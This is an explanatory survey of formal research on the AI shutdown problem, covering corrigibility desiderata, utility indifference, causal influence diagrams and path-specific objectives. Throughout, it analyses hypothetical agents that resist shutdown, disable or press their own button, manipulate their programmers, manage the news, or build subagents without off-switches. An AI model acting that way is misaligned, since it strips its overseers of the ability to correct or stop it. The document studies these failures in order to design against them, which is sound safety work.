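# Formal Definitions of Not Interfering with AI Shutdown

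## What the shutdown problem asks of an agent

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, that shuts down when people tell it to, leaves that decision to them, and otherwise does its work well. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem the form that later work has mostly adopted, in which a machine has a shutdown button and the question is what goals would keep it from interfering with the button. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed several answers, and they disagree about what the agent should be like as well as how to build it. Some want an agent that is indifferent to the button, while others want one that actively helps people use it.

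Most software does not raise the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could turn it off and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The problem arises with an agent that can take its off-switch into account and can affect it, directly or through people. Such an agent might disable the switch, make promises or threats, or copy itself to another server. This literature uses words like "know" and "want" as shorthand, and Thornley invites readers who object to them to think of an agent that acts as if it knew and wanted things.

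### Why staying on usually pays

The standard model of a goal-directed agent is the expected-utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns to that outcome if it takes the action. The maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.

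*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the 2015 paper, explains the consequences with the example of a gambler. A coin flip pays $100 or $10, so it is worth $55 on average. The casino then offers to cut the large prize to $90 and raise its chance to three in four. The new gamble is worth $70, so the gambler should accept, giving up $10 of the large prize to make it more likely. For many agents, staying on is like the large prize and shutdown is like the small one. Such an agent will give up some of its task's value to improve its chance of carrying out the task.

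Omohundro (2008) was early to conclude that, without special precautions, a robot with no goal except to play chess "will resist being turned off". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his site Self-Aware Systems, explains why. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no more chess, so it has very low utility, and the robot acquires the subgoal of preventing it. A utility function about chess includes no penalty for harming the person who reaches for the plug. Soares and colleagues extend the point from switching an agent off to correcting its goals. An agent with utility function *U* generally scores better by *U* if it goes on maximising *U*, even after it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function.

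Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that what serves one goal need not serve the whole set. A claim that agents in general have a reason to avoid shutdown therefore needs assumptions about which goals they have and how heavily each one counts. This objection is sound against the general claim, but it has little force for an agent whose utility function covers a single task and does not include shutdown, because comparing expected utilities is enough to give that agent a reason to avoid shutdown. By the same calculation, an agent that prefers shutdown to continuing has a reason to bring shutdown about.

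### The marks of a corrigible agent

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent must "at least tolerate and preferably assist" its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself and creates new systems, which means that any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

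The phrase "at least tolerate and preferably assist" contains two standards. Toleration requires only that the agent not interfere, while assistance requires it to act. The third mark is closer to assistance, so an agent that neither helps nor hinders its shutdown would meet the lower standard in the first mark but fall short of the third, because it would leave a broken button unrepaired.

### A button and three moments

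Soares and colleagues simplify the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action *a₁*. The programmers then choose whether to press the shutdown button, and the agent makes an observation *o* that shows whether they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action *a₂*, which may be to shut down. A utility function *U(a₁, o, a₂)* scores the whole sequence.

The agent works backwards through these steps. For each first action and each observation, it finds the second action that maximises *U*; call this *A₂(a₁, o)*. It then chooses the first action with the highest value of

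Σₒ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)),

where p(o ; a₁) is the probability that the agent assigns to observing *o* after doing *a₁*. The trouble enters through that probability. Because it depends on *a₁*, the agent can use its first action to change the odds of a press.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The task utility, *U_N*, is their first attempt at writing down what they want done, and they do not fully trust it. The shutdown utility, *U_S*, rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single *U* that meets five formal desiderata:

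1. *U* must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* must give it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. *U* must give it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. *U* must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is any program, machine or successor that the agent builds or sets running.)
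5. In all other respects, the agent should maximise *U_N*.

Four of the five requirements are deliberately stated in terms of incentives. A simpler design would keep the agent's original goal and add penalties for acts such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reply that the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to influence them that the written definition of deception misses. They consider a system that runs such a search badly designed, even if the search is bound to fail, and want an agent that has nothing to gain from searching.

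The model assumes that the programmers can write *U_S* at all, which its inventors call unrealistic. Suppose the agent is halfway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal comes. Letting go of all its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built first would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

### From the early action to the outcome

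Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, extend the three steps to five: an early action *D₁*, the human's request *H*, a later action *D₂*, the shutdown *S*, and the outcome *U*. They write *H* = 0 for a request to shut down and *S* = 0 for a shutdown. Their *U* measures how well things turn out for the human, whereas the *U* of Soares and colleagues is the function the agent maximises.

One example is a highly competent future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop. If the person does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

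The later action is kept separate from the shutdown because the two may not match. An agent may decide to stop while subagents it built earlier keep running, and *S* = 0 requires that they stop too. Or the human may pull the plug, and then shutdown happens regardless of what the agent decides.

Carey and Everitt draw the chain as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of decisions, events and utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides, and every other arrow shows that one thing affects another. A missing arrow can make the analysis wrong. For example, *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares two diagrams of a situation in which a variable *X* affects the utility, and only the diagram with an arrow from *X* to the utility shows the agent's incentive to control *X*. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes at each decision for every possible observation.

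The diagrams come with an operation called an *intervention*. The expression do(*H* = 0) means that someone sets the request by hand, cutting it off from whatever would normally lead a person to make it. This differs from waiting until a request occurs and watching what follows. Imagine a chatbot so engaging that no user ever asks it to stop. Its record contains no ignored request, and the record is worthless as evidence of obedience, because the case never arose. Carey and Everitt therefore define obedience with an intervention:

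P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Obedience means that if a shutdown request came, the agent would certainly shut down, no matter how unlikely it had made that request. Obedience and two further conditions together make up *shutdown instructability*, which tests the agent's behaviour rather than its goals.

### Kinds of conduct

The chain makes it possible to say what an agent is doing to its own shutdown, and when.

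| Conduct | Place on the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Later action, after a request | The agent stops, and so does everything it set running |
| Refuse | Later action, after a request | The chatbot opens a new window and carries on |
| Prevent | Early action, before a request | The agent disables the button or talks people out of pressing it |
| Cause | Early action, before a request | The agent does damage so that people will press the button |
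| Assist | Usually an early action, on the link from request to shutdown or on what the human knows | The agent repairs a broken button or reports the fault |
| Fail to assist | Usually an omission at the early stage | The agent notices the fault and keeps quiet |

An agent can prevent shutdown without making a shutdown request less likely. For example, it could build a subagent with no off-switch, so that a later request no longer leads to a complete shutdown.

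Some conduct fits two rows of the table. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince its programmers that it is corrigible itself. This makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, yet nobody would accuse the agent of manipulation. Conversely, an agent that tells its operators about a dangerous flaw in its own goals is informing them, but it is also making a press more likely. The third desideratum forbids any incentive to cause a press, with no exception for honest warnings.

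Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown from his version of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. He also replaces the button with a request, which people can make in any form. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps both bans but makes each depend on the current instruction. Blocking shutdown should never be the agent's best choice when the instruction is to shut down, and causing it should never be the best choice when the instruction is to continue. This is tidier, but it assumes the instruction is correct, and the agent in the warning case is trying to give people the information they need to issue a correct one.

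The formal list distinguishes preventing shutdown from failing to assist with it more sharply than the informal list does. None of the five desiderata mentions repairing the button or telling anyone that it has broken. The fifth even discourages repairs, since they take time the agent could spend pursuing *U_N*. An agent could fully satisfy the first three even if the button stopped working because of a fault the agent had no part in.

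### A running example

Thornley studies a situation in which an agent can *Leave* the shutdown button alone, try to *Prevent* a press, or try to *Cause* one. This report uses Thorstad's name for the last option, *Press*, so that "cause" can refer to that kind of conduct in general. Let the chance of a press be 0.4 under Leave, 0.1 under Prevent and 0.9 under Press. The task is worth 10 to the agent if the button stays unpressed. Prevent and Press both use time or resources, which reduces the value of the task by *c* = 1. Shutdown is worth *s*, which the designer can choose.

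| Option | Chance of a press | Value of the task if unpressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4*s* = 6 + 0.4*s* |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*s* = 8.1 + 0.1*s* |
| Press | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*s* = 0.9 + 0.9*s* |

If the designer ignores shutdown and *s* is 0, the three options are worth 6, 8.1 and 0.9, so the agent chooses Prevent despite the penalty of 1. Raising *s* changes the comparison, but Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen value gives the agent an incentive to either cause or prevent a button press.

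The costs are an addition to Thornley's basic setting, in which the three options differ only in the probability of a press. In the online discussion of his theorems, *The shutdown problem*, he agrees with a critic that an agent should not hold the chance of its shutdown constant in every situation, and explains that he deliberately limited his setting to choices that can influence nothing else. Adding a cost makes the meaning of *neutral* definite. A neutral agent will not accept any cost to make its own shutdown come sooner or later, so here it must choose Leave.

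The example covers only part of the chain. Pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately, so it has no later chance to refuse, and it has no subagents that could keep running.

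## Utility indifference and its two failures

In the running example, a badly chosen value of *s* gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press, so one could look for a value at which it gains from neither. *Utility indifference* is the proposal to compensate the agent so that it expects the same utility whether or not people ask it to shut down. The agent is then supposed to leave the button alone because it gains nothing by influencing the button.

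### The right price for shutdown

Leave is worth 6 + 0.4*s* and Prevent is worth 8.1 + 0.1*s*, so Leave is better than Prevent once *s* passes 7. Press is worth 0.9 + 0.9*s* and overtakes Leave once *s* passes 10.2. The agent therefore blocks the button if the designer sets *s* below 7, leaves it alone if *s* is between 7 and 10.2, and presses it if *s* is above 10.2.

That window depends on *c*, the cost of interfering. For a general *c*, Prevent is worth 0.9(10 − *c*) + 0.1*s* and Press is worth 0.1(10 − *c*) + 0.9*s*. Leave is best only if

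10 − 3*c* < *s* < 10 + 0.2*c*.

The lower edge moves faster because an agent that chooses Prevent usually goes on to do the task, so it bears the cost nine times in ten, while an agent that chooses Press bears it one time in ten. At *c* = 0.1 the window runs from 9.7 to 10.02, and at *c* = 0 only the value 10 remains. The window is narrowest for the agents that matter most, those good at influencing people and machinery, because they can interfere at low cost. It is especially hard to hit when goals come from training, since nobody sets their values by hand.

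Soares and colleagues prove the general version. They compare a default action *a\** with a manipulative action *a⁻* that scores lower on the task but makes a press less likely. By their Theorem 1, there is a threshold for the utility of shutting down after a press, and below it the agent prefers to manipulate. The proof supplies one:

v_N(a⁻) − χ · p(no press ; a\*) / δ.

Here v_N(a) is the value of action a if the button is not pressed, χ is how much manipulation reduces that value, and δ is how much manipulation raises the probability of no press. For Prevent, the threshold is 9 − 1 × 0.6/0.3 = 7. Theorem 2 shows that above some threshold the agent instead prefers to cause a press. For Press, this threshold is 9 + 1 × 0.6/0.5 = 10.2. Soares and colleagues consider an incentive to cause a press potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately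 do harm until the programmers press it.

Their first remedy is to set the utility of shutdown equal to the highest task utility that the agent could reach if the button were not pressed, which is 10 here. Leave is then worth 10, Prevent 9.1 and Press 9.9, so the agent chooses Leave. This works only until the agent's prospects change. Suppose a breakdown cuts the value of the task to 6, or 5 if the agent interferes. Leave is now worth 7.6 and Press 9.5, so the agent presses the button. If a windfall instead raises the value of the task to 20, Leave is worth 16 and Prevent 18.1, so the agent prevents the press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. The designer would have to know the agent's prospects in advance and keep adjusting the utility of shutdown as they changed.

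### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, had already proposed a way to make the adjustment automatic. He imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint that it is turning against people. A very intelligent system would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if the system valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful betrayal, it would most likely leave all three alone even if it did betray people, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The guard could then still destroy it.

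To arrange this by hand, designers would need to know how much the system values betrayal, and if they knew that, they could simply make betrayal worthless. Armstrong's method does without this knowledge. The designers need access to the system's utility function *u* and the ability to change it, but they need not understand what it rewards. They pick a chance event *X* with two outcomes and arrange for *X* = 1 to set off the explosives with very high probability. They then group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to *X*. Within a group, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds where *X* = 1 and U(E₀) the average where *X* = 0. The corrected function *v* changes only the worlds where *X* = 1:

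v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The two averages are now equal in every group. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising *v* makes the same decisions before *X* whatever the probability that *X* = 1. Designers who know *u* only roughly can still check *v*, because its average over any set of histories they can tell apart should be the same whether or not *X* = 1.

Armstrong recommends that *X* be something like a quantum measurement, with a fixed probability and a result the system cannot predict. If the system became certain that *X* = 0 could not happen, the correction would require the average utility of worlds with zero probability, which is zero divided by zero. A shutdown button lacks both properties because a person decides whether to press it, and the agent can influence or predict that person.

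### A payment after the press

Soares and colleagues fit the idea to their three-step model by adding a compensating term *f(a₁)*. If no press comes, the agent's utility is *U_N*. If a press comes, it is *U_S* + *f(a₁)*, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press ; a₁] − E[U_S | press ; a₁].

The first expectation is the average task utility over the cases in which the agent does *a₁* and no press follows. Adding it compensates the agent for the work it loses by shutting down, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second expectation is the average shutdown utility over the cases in which a press follows *a₁*. Subtracting it removes any reason to cause a press.

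The definition's apparent circularity is harmless. The term *f* depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on *U*, which contains *f*. But by the time of the press, *f(a₁)* is a fixed amount, and adding it to every remaining option does not change which option is best.

In the running example the compensating term has this effect:

| Option | Value if unpressed | Payment *f* | Value if pressed, *s* + *f* | Expected utility |
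|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 10 − *s* | 10 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 |
| Prevent | 9 | 9 − *s* | 9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9 |
| Press | 9 | 9 − *s* | 9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9 |

*s* and the chance of a press no longer affect the agent's choice. Each option is worth its value without a press, so the agent chooses Leave whenever interfering lowers that value at all.

Soares and colleagues prove three general results. By Theorem 3, an agent that observes a press then acts exactly as a maximiser of *U_S* would, so it meets the requirement to shut down when someone presses the button. By Theorem 4, the expected utility of any first action equals E[U_N | no press ; a₁], so the agent will not give up any task value just to change the chance of a press. By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of *U_N* would if it believed that no press was coming, and it continues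 to act that way if none comes.

Utility indifference is a strong answer to what "neither helping nor hindering" could mean. Designers don't need to penalize interference, because the agent never gains by surviving. In the running example, the agent is neutral.

But this neutrality does not protect the button from side effects. If Prevent made the task worth 10.1, perhaps because the quickest route for a new cable ran through the button's wiring, the agent would choose Prevent. If interfering did not lower the agent's utility, the three options would tie at 10 and the theorems would not determine which one it chose.

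### The machine that ignores the signal

The agent's indifference to shutdown extends to things that people need it to care about. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that safely stops the machines when it receives a shutdown signal, or save a little time by leaving that feature out.

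Suppose the obedient software has a task value of 10 and a shutdown utility of 0. The disobedient software has a task value of 10.01 and a shutdown utility of −1,000, because *U_S* heavily penalizes machines that keep running after a press. After a press, utility indifference adds a correction equal to the task value minus the shutdown utility. This is 10 − 0 = 10 for the obedient software and 10.01 − (−1,000) = 1,010.01 for the disobedient software. With the disobedient software, the agent therefore gets −1,000 + 1,010.01 = 10.01 after a press, the same as without one. The obedient software gives it only 10 in either case, so the agent writes the disobedient software.

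Theorem 6 is the general result that if one action has even slightly higher task value than another, the agent prefers it, no matter how much worse it scores on *U_S*. The agent therefore fails the fourth desideratum, which requires obedient subagents.

*Utility indifference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of *U_S* and credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper. If the agent makes its own shutdown go worse, the compensating term rises by the same amount. This creates a dilemma for an agent that makes a series of decisions. If it plans with the term's current value, it will disapprove of its later versions, which will use different values. If it plans with the values as they will be recalculated, it behaves as if *U_S* did not exist. Such an agent, if it can rewrite its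 own code, has no reason to keep its shutdown function, since a larger compensating term would make up for any harm from deleting it.

This limits Theorem 3. After a button press, the agent chooses to shut down, provided it has not rewritten itself. The theorem does not cover machines the agent has already set running.

Armstrong saw a version of the risk in 2010. He treats the correction as a filter on the utility function and expects a self-improving system to keep the filter when it changes the function, since the filter does the system no harm. He adds that this is not guaranteed. For example, the system might place more value on betrayal in worlds where the event *X* never happens, which the correction does not cover.

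### Managing the news

The other failure comes from the condition "given no press" in the compensation term. By Theorem 4, the agent cares how well the task goes in the cases where the button isn't pressed, and it may be able to choose which cases those are.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent observes whether the button has been pressed and how the coin landed. The task is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It can instead build a tiny arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average task utility given no press is 10. The indifference correction makes shutdown after tails worth 10 as well. The arm therefore raises expected utility from 5 to 10, so the agent builds it.

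The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent now receives compensation for every tails as if the coin had landed heads. Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would learn from having taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

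An arm that presses the button on heads has the opposite effect. The unpressed cases would all be tails, so the agent's expected utility would be 0, and removing the arm would raise it to 5. The agent therefore has an incentive to cause a press after bad news and prevent one after good news, which breaks the third and second desiderata. Theorem 4 rules out giving up utility to change the overall chance of a press, but the agent can still arrange when a press happens.

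The consequences get worse as the stakes rise. If the agent ensures a press after every loss, a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a task utility of 100 and nothing otherwise is worth 100 to it, so it prefers the gamble to a certain 10. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues also consider an agent whose programmers would shut it down after an event that *U_N* scores as very good news. That agent would have an incentive to change the programmers. Since the programmers do not fully trust *U_N*, they may need the button for exactly this sort of event.

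Arbital discusses a formula without a compensating payment, which helps to separate the two failures. The agent gives the two utility functions fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press:

0.75 × E[U_N | no press ; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press ; a].

This agent would write the obedient software. The disobedient version would gain it 0.75 × 0.01 on the task but lose it 0.25 × 1,000 on shutdown, with no compensating utility to offset the loss. The agent would still manage the news, as in Arbital's example of an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. No asteroid then strikes in the cases where the button isn't pressed, so the agent behaves as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. It would likewise act as if a lottery ticket had a 75% chance of winning. The subagent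 failure comes from the compensating utility, while managing the news comes from averaging over the cases where the button isn't pressed.

### Why one failure looks easier to repair

Soares and colleagues think that managing the news may be fixable. The agent mistakenly treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. It could instead ask what the task would be worth if the button stayed unpressed and everything else, including the coin, stayed the same. The coin would then be fair with or without the arm, both actions would be worth 5, and the agent would have no reason to build the arm. They left the details to later work. *Causal indifference* is one way to fill them in, and it replaces conditioning on the request with intervening on it.

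*Corrigibility* finds the subagent failure trickier, because compensating the agent for utility that it destroys in the event of shutdown is central to the balancing. The failure also exposes a conflict between two of the paper's desiderata. The fifth asks the agent to maximise *U_N* in all other respects. On a strict reading, an agent that has not yet seen the button pressed should act exactly as a *U_N*-maximiser would, and a *U_N*-maximiser takes 10.01 over 10. So an agent that strictly meets the fifth desideratum will fail the fourth whenever making its subagents obedient yields even slightly less *U_N*.

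The designer therefore has to decide how much task value the agent should give up to keep its shutdown working. Soares and colleagues reject "at all costs", since such an agent could spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The fixed-weight formula contains an exchange rate, but the designer has to choose both that rate and a scale for *U_S*. A different version of indifference, in a paper by Armstrong that was still forthcoming in 2015, avoids the subagent failure, but Soares and colleagues report that its agents act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles. They conclude that there may be no simple combination of *U_N* and *U_S* that works, and that a solution may require giving up utility maximisation.

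A related idea has succeeded with simpler agents. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and called an agent *interruptible* if people can force it to do nothing for a while without its learning to avoid the interruption. As Arbital explains, a standard Q-learning agent is already interruptible, because it values a situation by the best outcome it could reach from there and ignores the interruption. A standard Sarsa agent learns from what actually happened, so it may learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating the agent as if it had received the reward it expected from its best action, which is a kind of compensation.

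However, these agents cannot modify themselves, so the subagent failure does not arise. Arbital attributes their good behaviour to a kind of blindness. A Q-learning agent cannot represent the possibility of an interruption, so, like MuZero, it does not raise the shutdown problem.

### The argument over how hard the problem is

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats two objections. Assigning shutdown a fixed utility works only for a moment, and a compensated agent would manage the news by influencing when it is shut down, for instance by terrifying its user after every setback. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with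 a really good idea.

Yudkowsky and Soares now wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". Whether the button has been pressed is one yes-or-no fact that should change what the agent is trying to do. It is hard to design an agent that lets such facts change its goals without removing the mechanism that allows this or manipulating people into giving the answer that is easiest to satisfy.

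Raemon (2025) reposted parts of the supplement on LessWrong under the title *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. He said that the intuitions gained from this work were the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard, and many of the replies questioned that inference. One commenter pointed out that the 2015 paper considers only expected-utility maximisers and gives weak reasons for doing so. Jan Kulveit argued that the axioms behind expected utility do not describe people, states, companies or language models, partly because they ignore the resources that computation uses, and that a toy problem assuming them may be unsolvable for that reason alone. Another participant said that strong confidence would require something like twenty papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way and mapping both the impossibility theorems and the ways around them.

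Defenders replied that expected utility is still the best available theory of rational agents. They also argued that a very capable agent would be under pressure to become a maximiser, to avoid a series of trades that together leave it worse off. That is a reason to study maximisers, but a handful of failed designs is not an impossibility proof. Theorems 1 to 6 concern one way of combining two utility functions in a three-step model. The 2015 paper said only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination will work, and the supplement concedes that far less effort has gone into the question than into string theory.

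One commenter in the same discussion argued that indifference, with a known adjustment, already solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals. In his example, Bob is travelling to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device calculates the expected travel time to each place from Bob's current location and adjusts his reward to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10, so he has no reason to press the button or to keep Alice from pressing it.

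The device adjusts for the traffic at the moment of the press, so Bob cannot escape a traffic jam by arranging for a press whenever he is stuck in one. Applied to the coin, the same rule would compensate the agent after tails with the value of the task after tails, which is 0, so the arm would bring it no benefit. But the rule requires someone to know what the task would have been worth after tails with no press, and once the arm is in place that case never occurs. This is the division by zero that led Armstrong to prefer a quantum event. The commenter answers that an actuary who knows everything that happened could work out the payment afterwards, but the actuary would need a causal model of what would have happened without the press.

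The subagent failure remains, and it appears in the commenter's own example. Suppose Bob could take a route that is one minute longer but passes near both the bridge and the cathedral, in case Alice presses the button. He will not take it, because he would be compensated for any delay. The commenter presents this as evidence that Bob's indifference is thorough. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent that installs the same button in every robot it builds, and Bob would not spend even a second doing so.

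## Removing the incentive to influence the shutdown request

Bob ignores the chance that his destination will change, so he does not prepare for it. A better design would have him prepare for both destinations but give him no reason to influence Alice's choice. Several researchers have used causal influence diagrams to look for such a design. In their view, an agent's reasons for interfering with a request depend on the paths from its decision to its utility, and a designer can remove the paths that pass through the request.

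### Incentives as paths in a diagram

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if influencing *X* is a way of gaining utility. *Agent Incentives* turns this into a definition by means of a hypothetical. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but *X* alone responds as though the agent had chosen some other action *d*. Write U(X_d) for the utility that results. The agent has an incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy, some *d* makes

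E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take in whatever the agent observes before it decides.

In the running example with *s* = 0, the agent chooses Prevent and expects a utility of 8.1. If the button alone responded as though the agent had chosen Leave, the chance of a press would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 and the expected utility would fall to 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Because the two expected utilities differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the press.

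Under this definition, even an agent that behaves well can have an incentive to influence the press. At *s* = 8 the agent chooses Leave, which is worth 9.2. But if the button alone responded as though the agent had chosen Prevent, the agent would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. It would therefore gain from influencing the press, and it chooses Leave only because of the cost of interfering. The incentive disappears only at *s* = 10.

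Checking an incentive this way requires all the numbers. *Agent Incentives* proves a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to a utility. If no such path exists, either the decision cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect the utility, so letting *X* respond to a different action does not change the utility. If such a path exists, the proof constructs a case with that diagram in which the incentive is present.

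"Admits" means that the incentive is possible. In the running example, the diagram has a path from the decision to the press, then to shutdown, then to the utility. This path exists for every value of *s*, including 10, where the incentive vanishes. The test can therefore rule out an incentive when the path is missing, but it cannot confirm one or show how strong it is. It also relies on the diagram showing the causal relationships correctly, and diagrams struggle to represent relationships that change over time.

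A designer can rarely prevent an agent's conduct from affecting the human's shutdown request, because an agent that works among people affects them, but the agent's objective is easier to change. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make the user more predictable. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts would still change the user, but the system would get no reward for the change.

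### Scoring an action along some paths only

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this approach to agents that make many decisions. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their examples include political beliefs, which designers may have no right to rank, and the price of an asset, which may be illegal to manipulate. A person's willingness to press a shutdown button is also delicate in this sense, because designers cannot easily specify when she should want to press it and a capable agent could talk her out of it.

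A *path-specific objective* scores an action by its effects along permitted paths. The designer picks a default action *ā* and estimates *Z_ā*, the course that the delicate state *Z* would take if the agent did *ā*. The score of any other action *a* is then

U(a, Z_ā),

the utility that results when the delicate state follows its default course and everything else responds to *a*. This has the same effect as deleting the arrows that lead from the agent's actions into the delicate state. No path then runs through that state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

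In the running example, the press is the delicate state and Leave is the default. Every option then has a 0.4 chance of a press. Leave is worth 6 + 0.4*s* as before, while Prevent and Press are both worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4*s* = 5.4 + 0.4*s*. The agent chooses Leave whatever the value of *s*, so the designer no longer has to find the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. The agent can take the long path for a reward of 1, or push the person into the river and take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. If the objective holds the person's position fixed at "on the path", the short path counts as blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes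 the short path. It responds to where the person is without trying to move them. This is roughly what people want from an agent with a shutdown button, which should respond to a press but not cause or prevent one.

The method depends on a good estimate of the default course. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state tends to evolve, or freezing that state at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive comes back. Experiments alone usually cannot provide this estimate, because effects along particular paths over more than one step cannot be identified from experimental data without further assumptions. The designer therefore needs a simulator or a causal model of what the person would have done.

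### Preparing for a request without influencing it

Causal indifference applies the same cut to the shutdown request. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)].

The causal indifference objective has two weighted terms. One measures how well the task would go if someone set the request to "carry on" by hand, and the other measures how well shutdown would go if someone set it to "stop". The agent's actions cannot change either weight. Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the early action to the request. A utility-indifferent agent plans its early action as if no request will come, whereas a causally indifferent agent gives weight to both possibilities.

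For example, the agent could build a new machine in two versions. The obedient version has a task value of 10 and a shutdown utility of 0. The version that ignores shutdown has a task value of 10.1 and a shutdown utility of −100. A utility-indifferent agent builds the second version for the extra 0.1, as it did with the construction software. Under causal indifference, the agent builds the obedient version, which scores 10 + 0 = 10, while the other scores 10.1 − 100 = −89.9.

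Causal indifference also passes the tests from the previous section. Leave scores 10 + *s*, while Prevent and Press each score 9 + *s*, and the arm brings no benefit in the coin example.

The result for the machine depends on the weights. If the request had weight *w* and the absence of a request had weight 1 − *w*, the agent would build the disobedient version whenever 0.1 × (1 − *w*) exceeded 100*w*, which happens when *w* is below about one in a thousand. Changing the scale of *U_S* has the same effect as changing the weight, so the designer still has to choose an exchange rate between the task and shutdown. A commenter on *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014), which Nate Soares posted under his username, argued that an agent that thinks it must take over the world to save it might build an army of subagents and judge that making them obedient is not worth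 the risk of failure. Scaling up *U_S* until it outweighs such a goal would make it dominate small everyday decisions. The commenter proposed a shutdown utility that penalises large failures much more heavily than small ones, which gives the designer more to specify.

An agent of this kind would also make some repairs. If the wire from the button to the agent broke, the agent would keep working after a press, which would score badly on *U_S*, so it has a reason to mend the wire. It has no such reason to mend a jammed button, since it plans as though someone will set the button's position directly. Nor does it have a reason to tell people what they need to know to press the button wisely, which Carey and Everitt name as the main gap in causal indifference. In the table of conduct, the agent assists on the link from request to shutdown but not on the link from the human's knowledge to the request.

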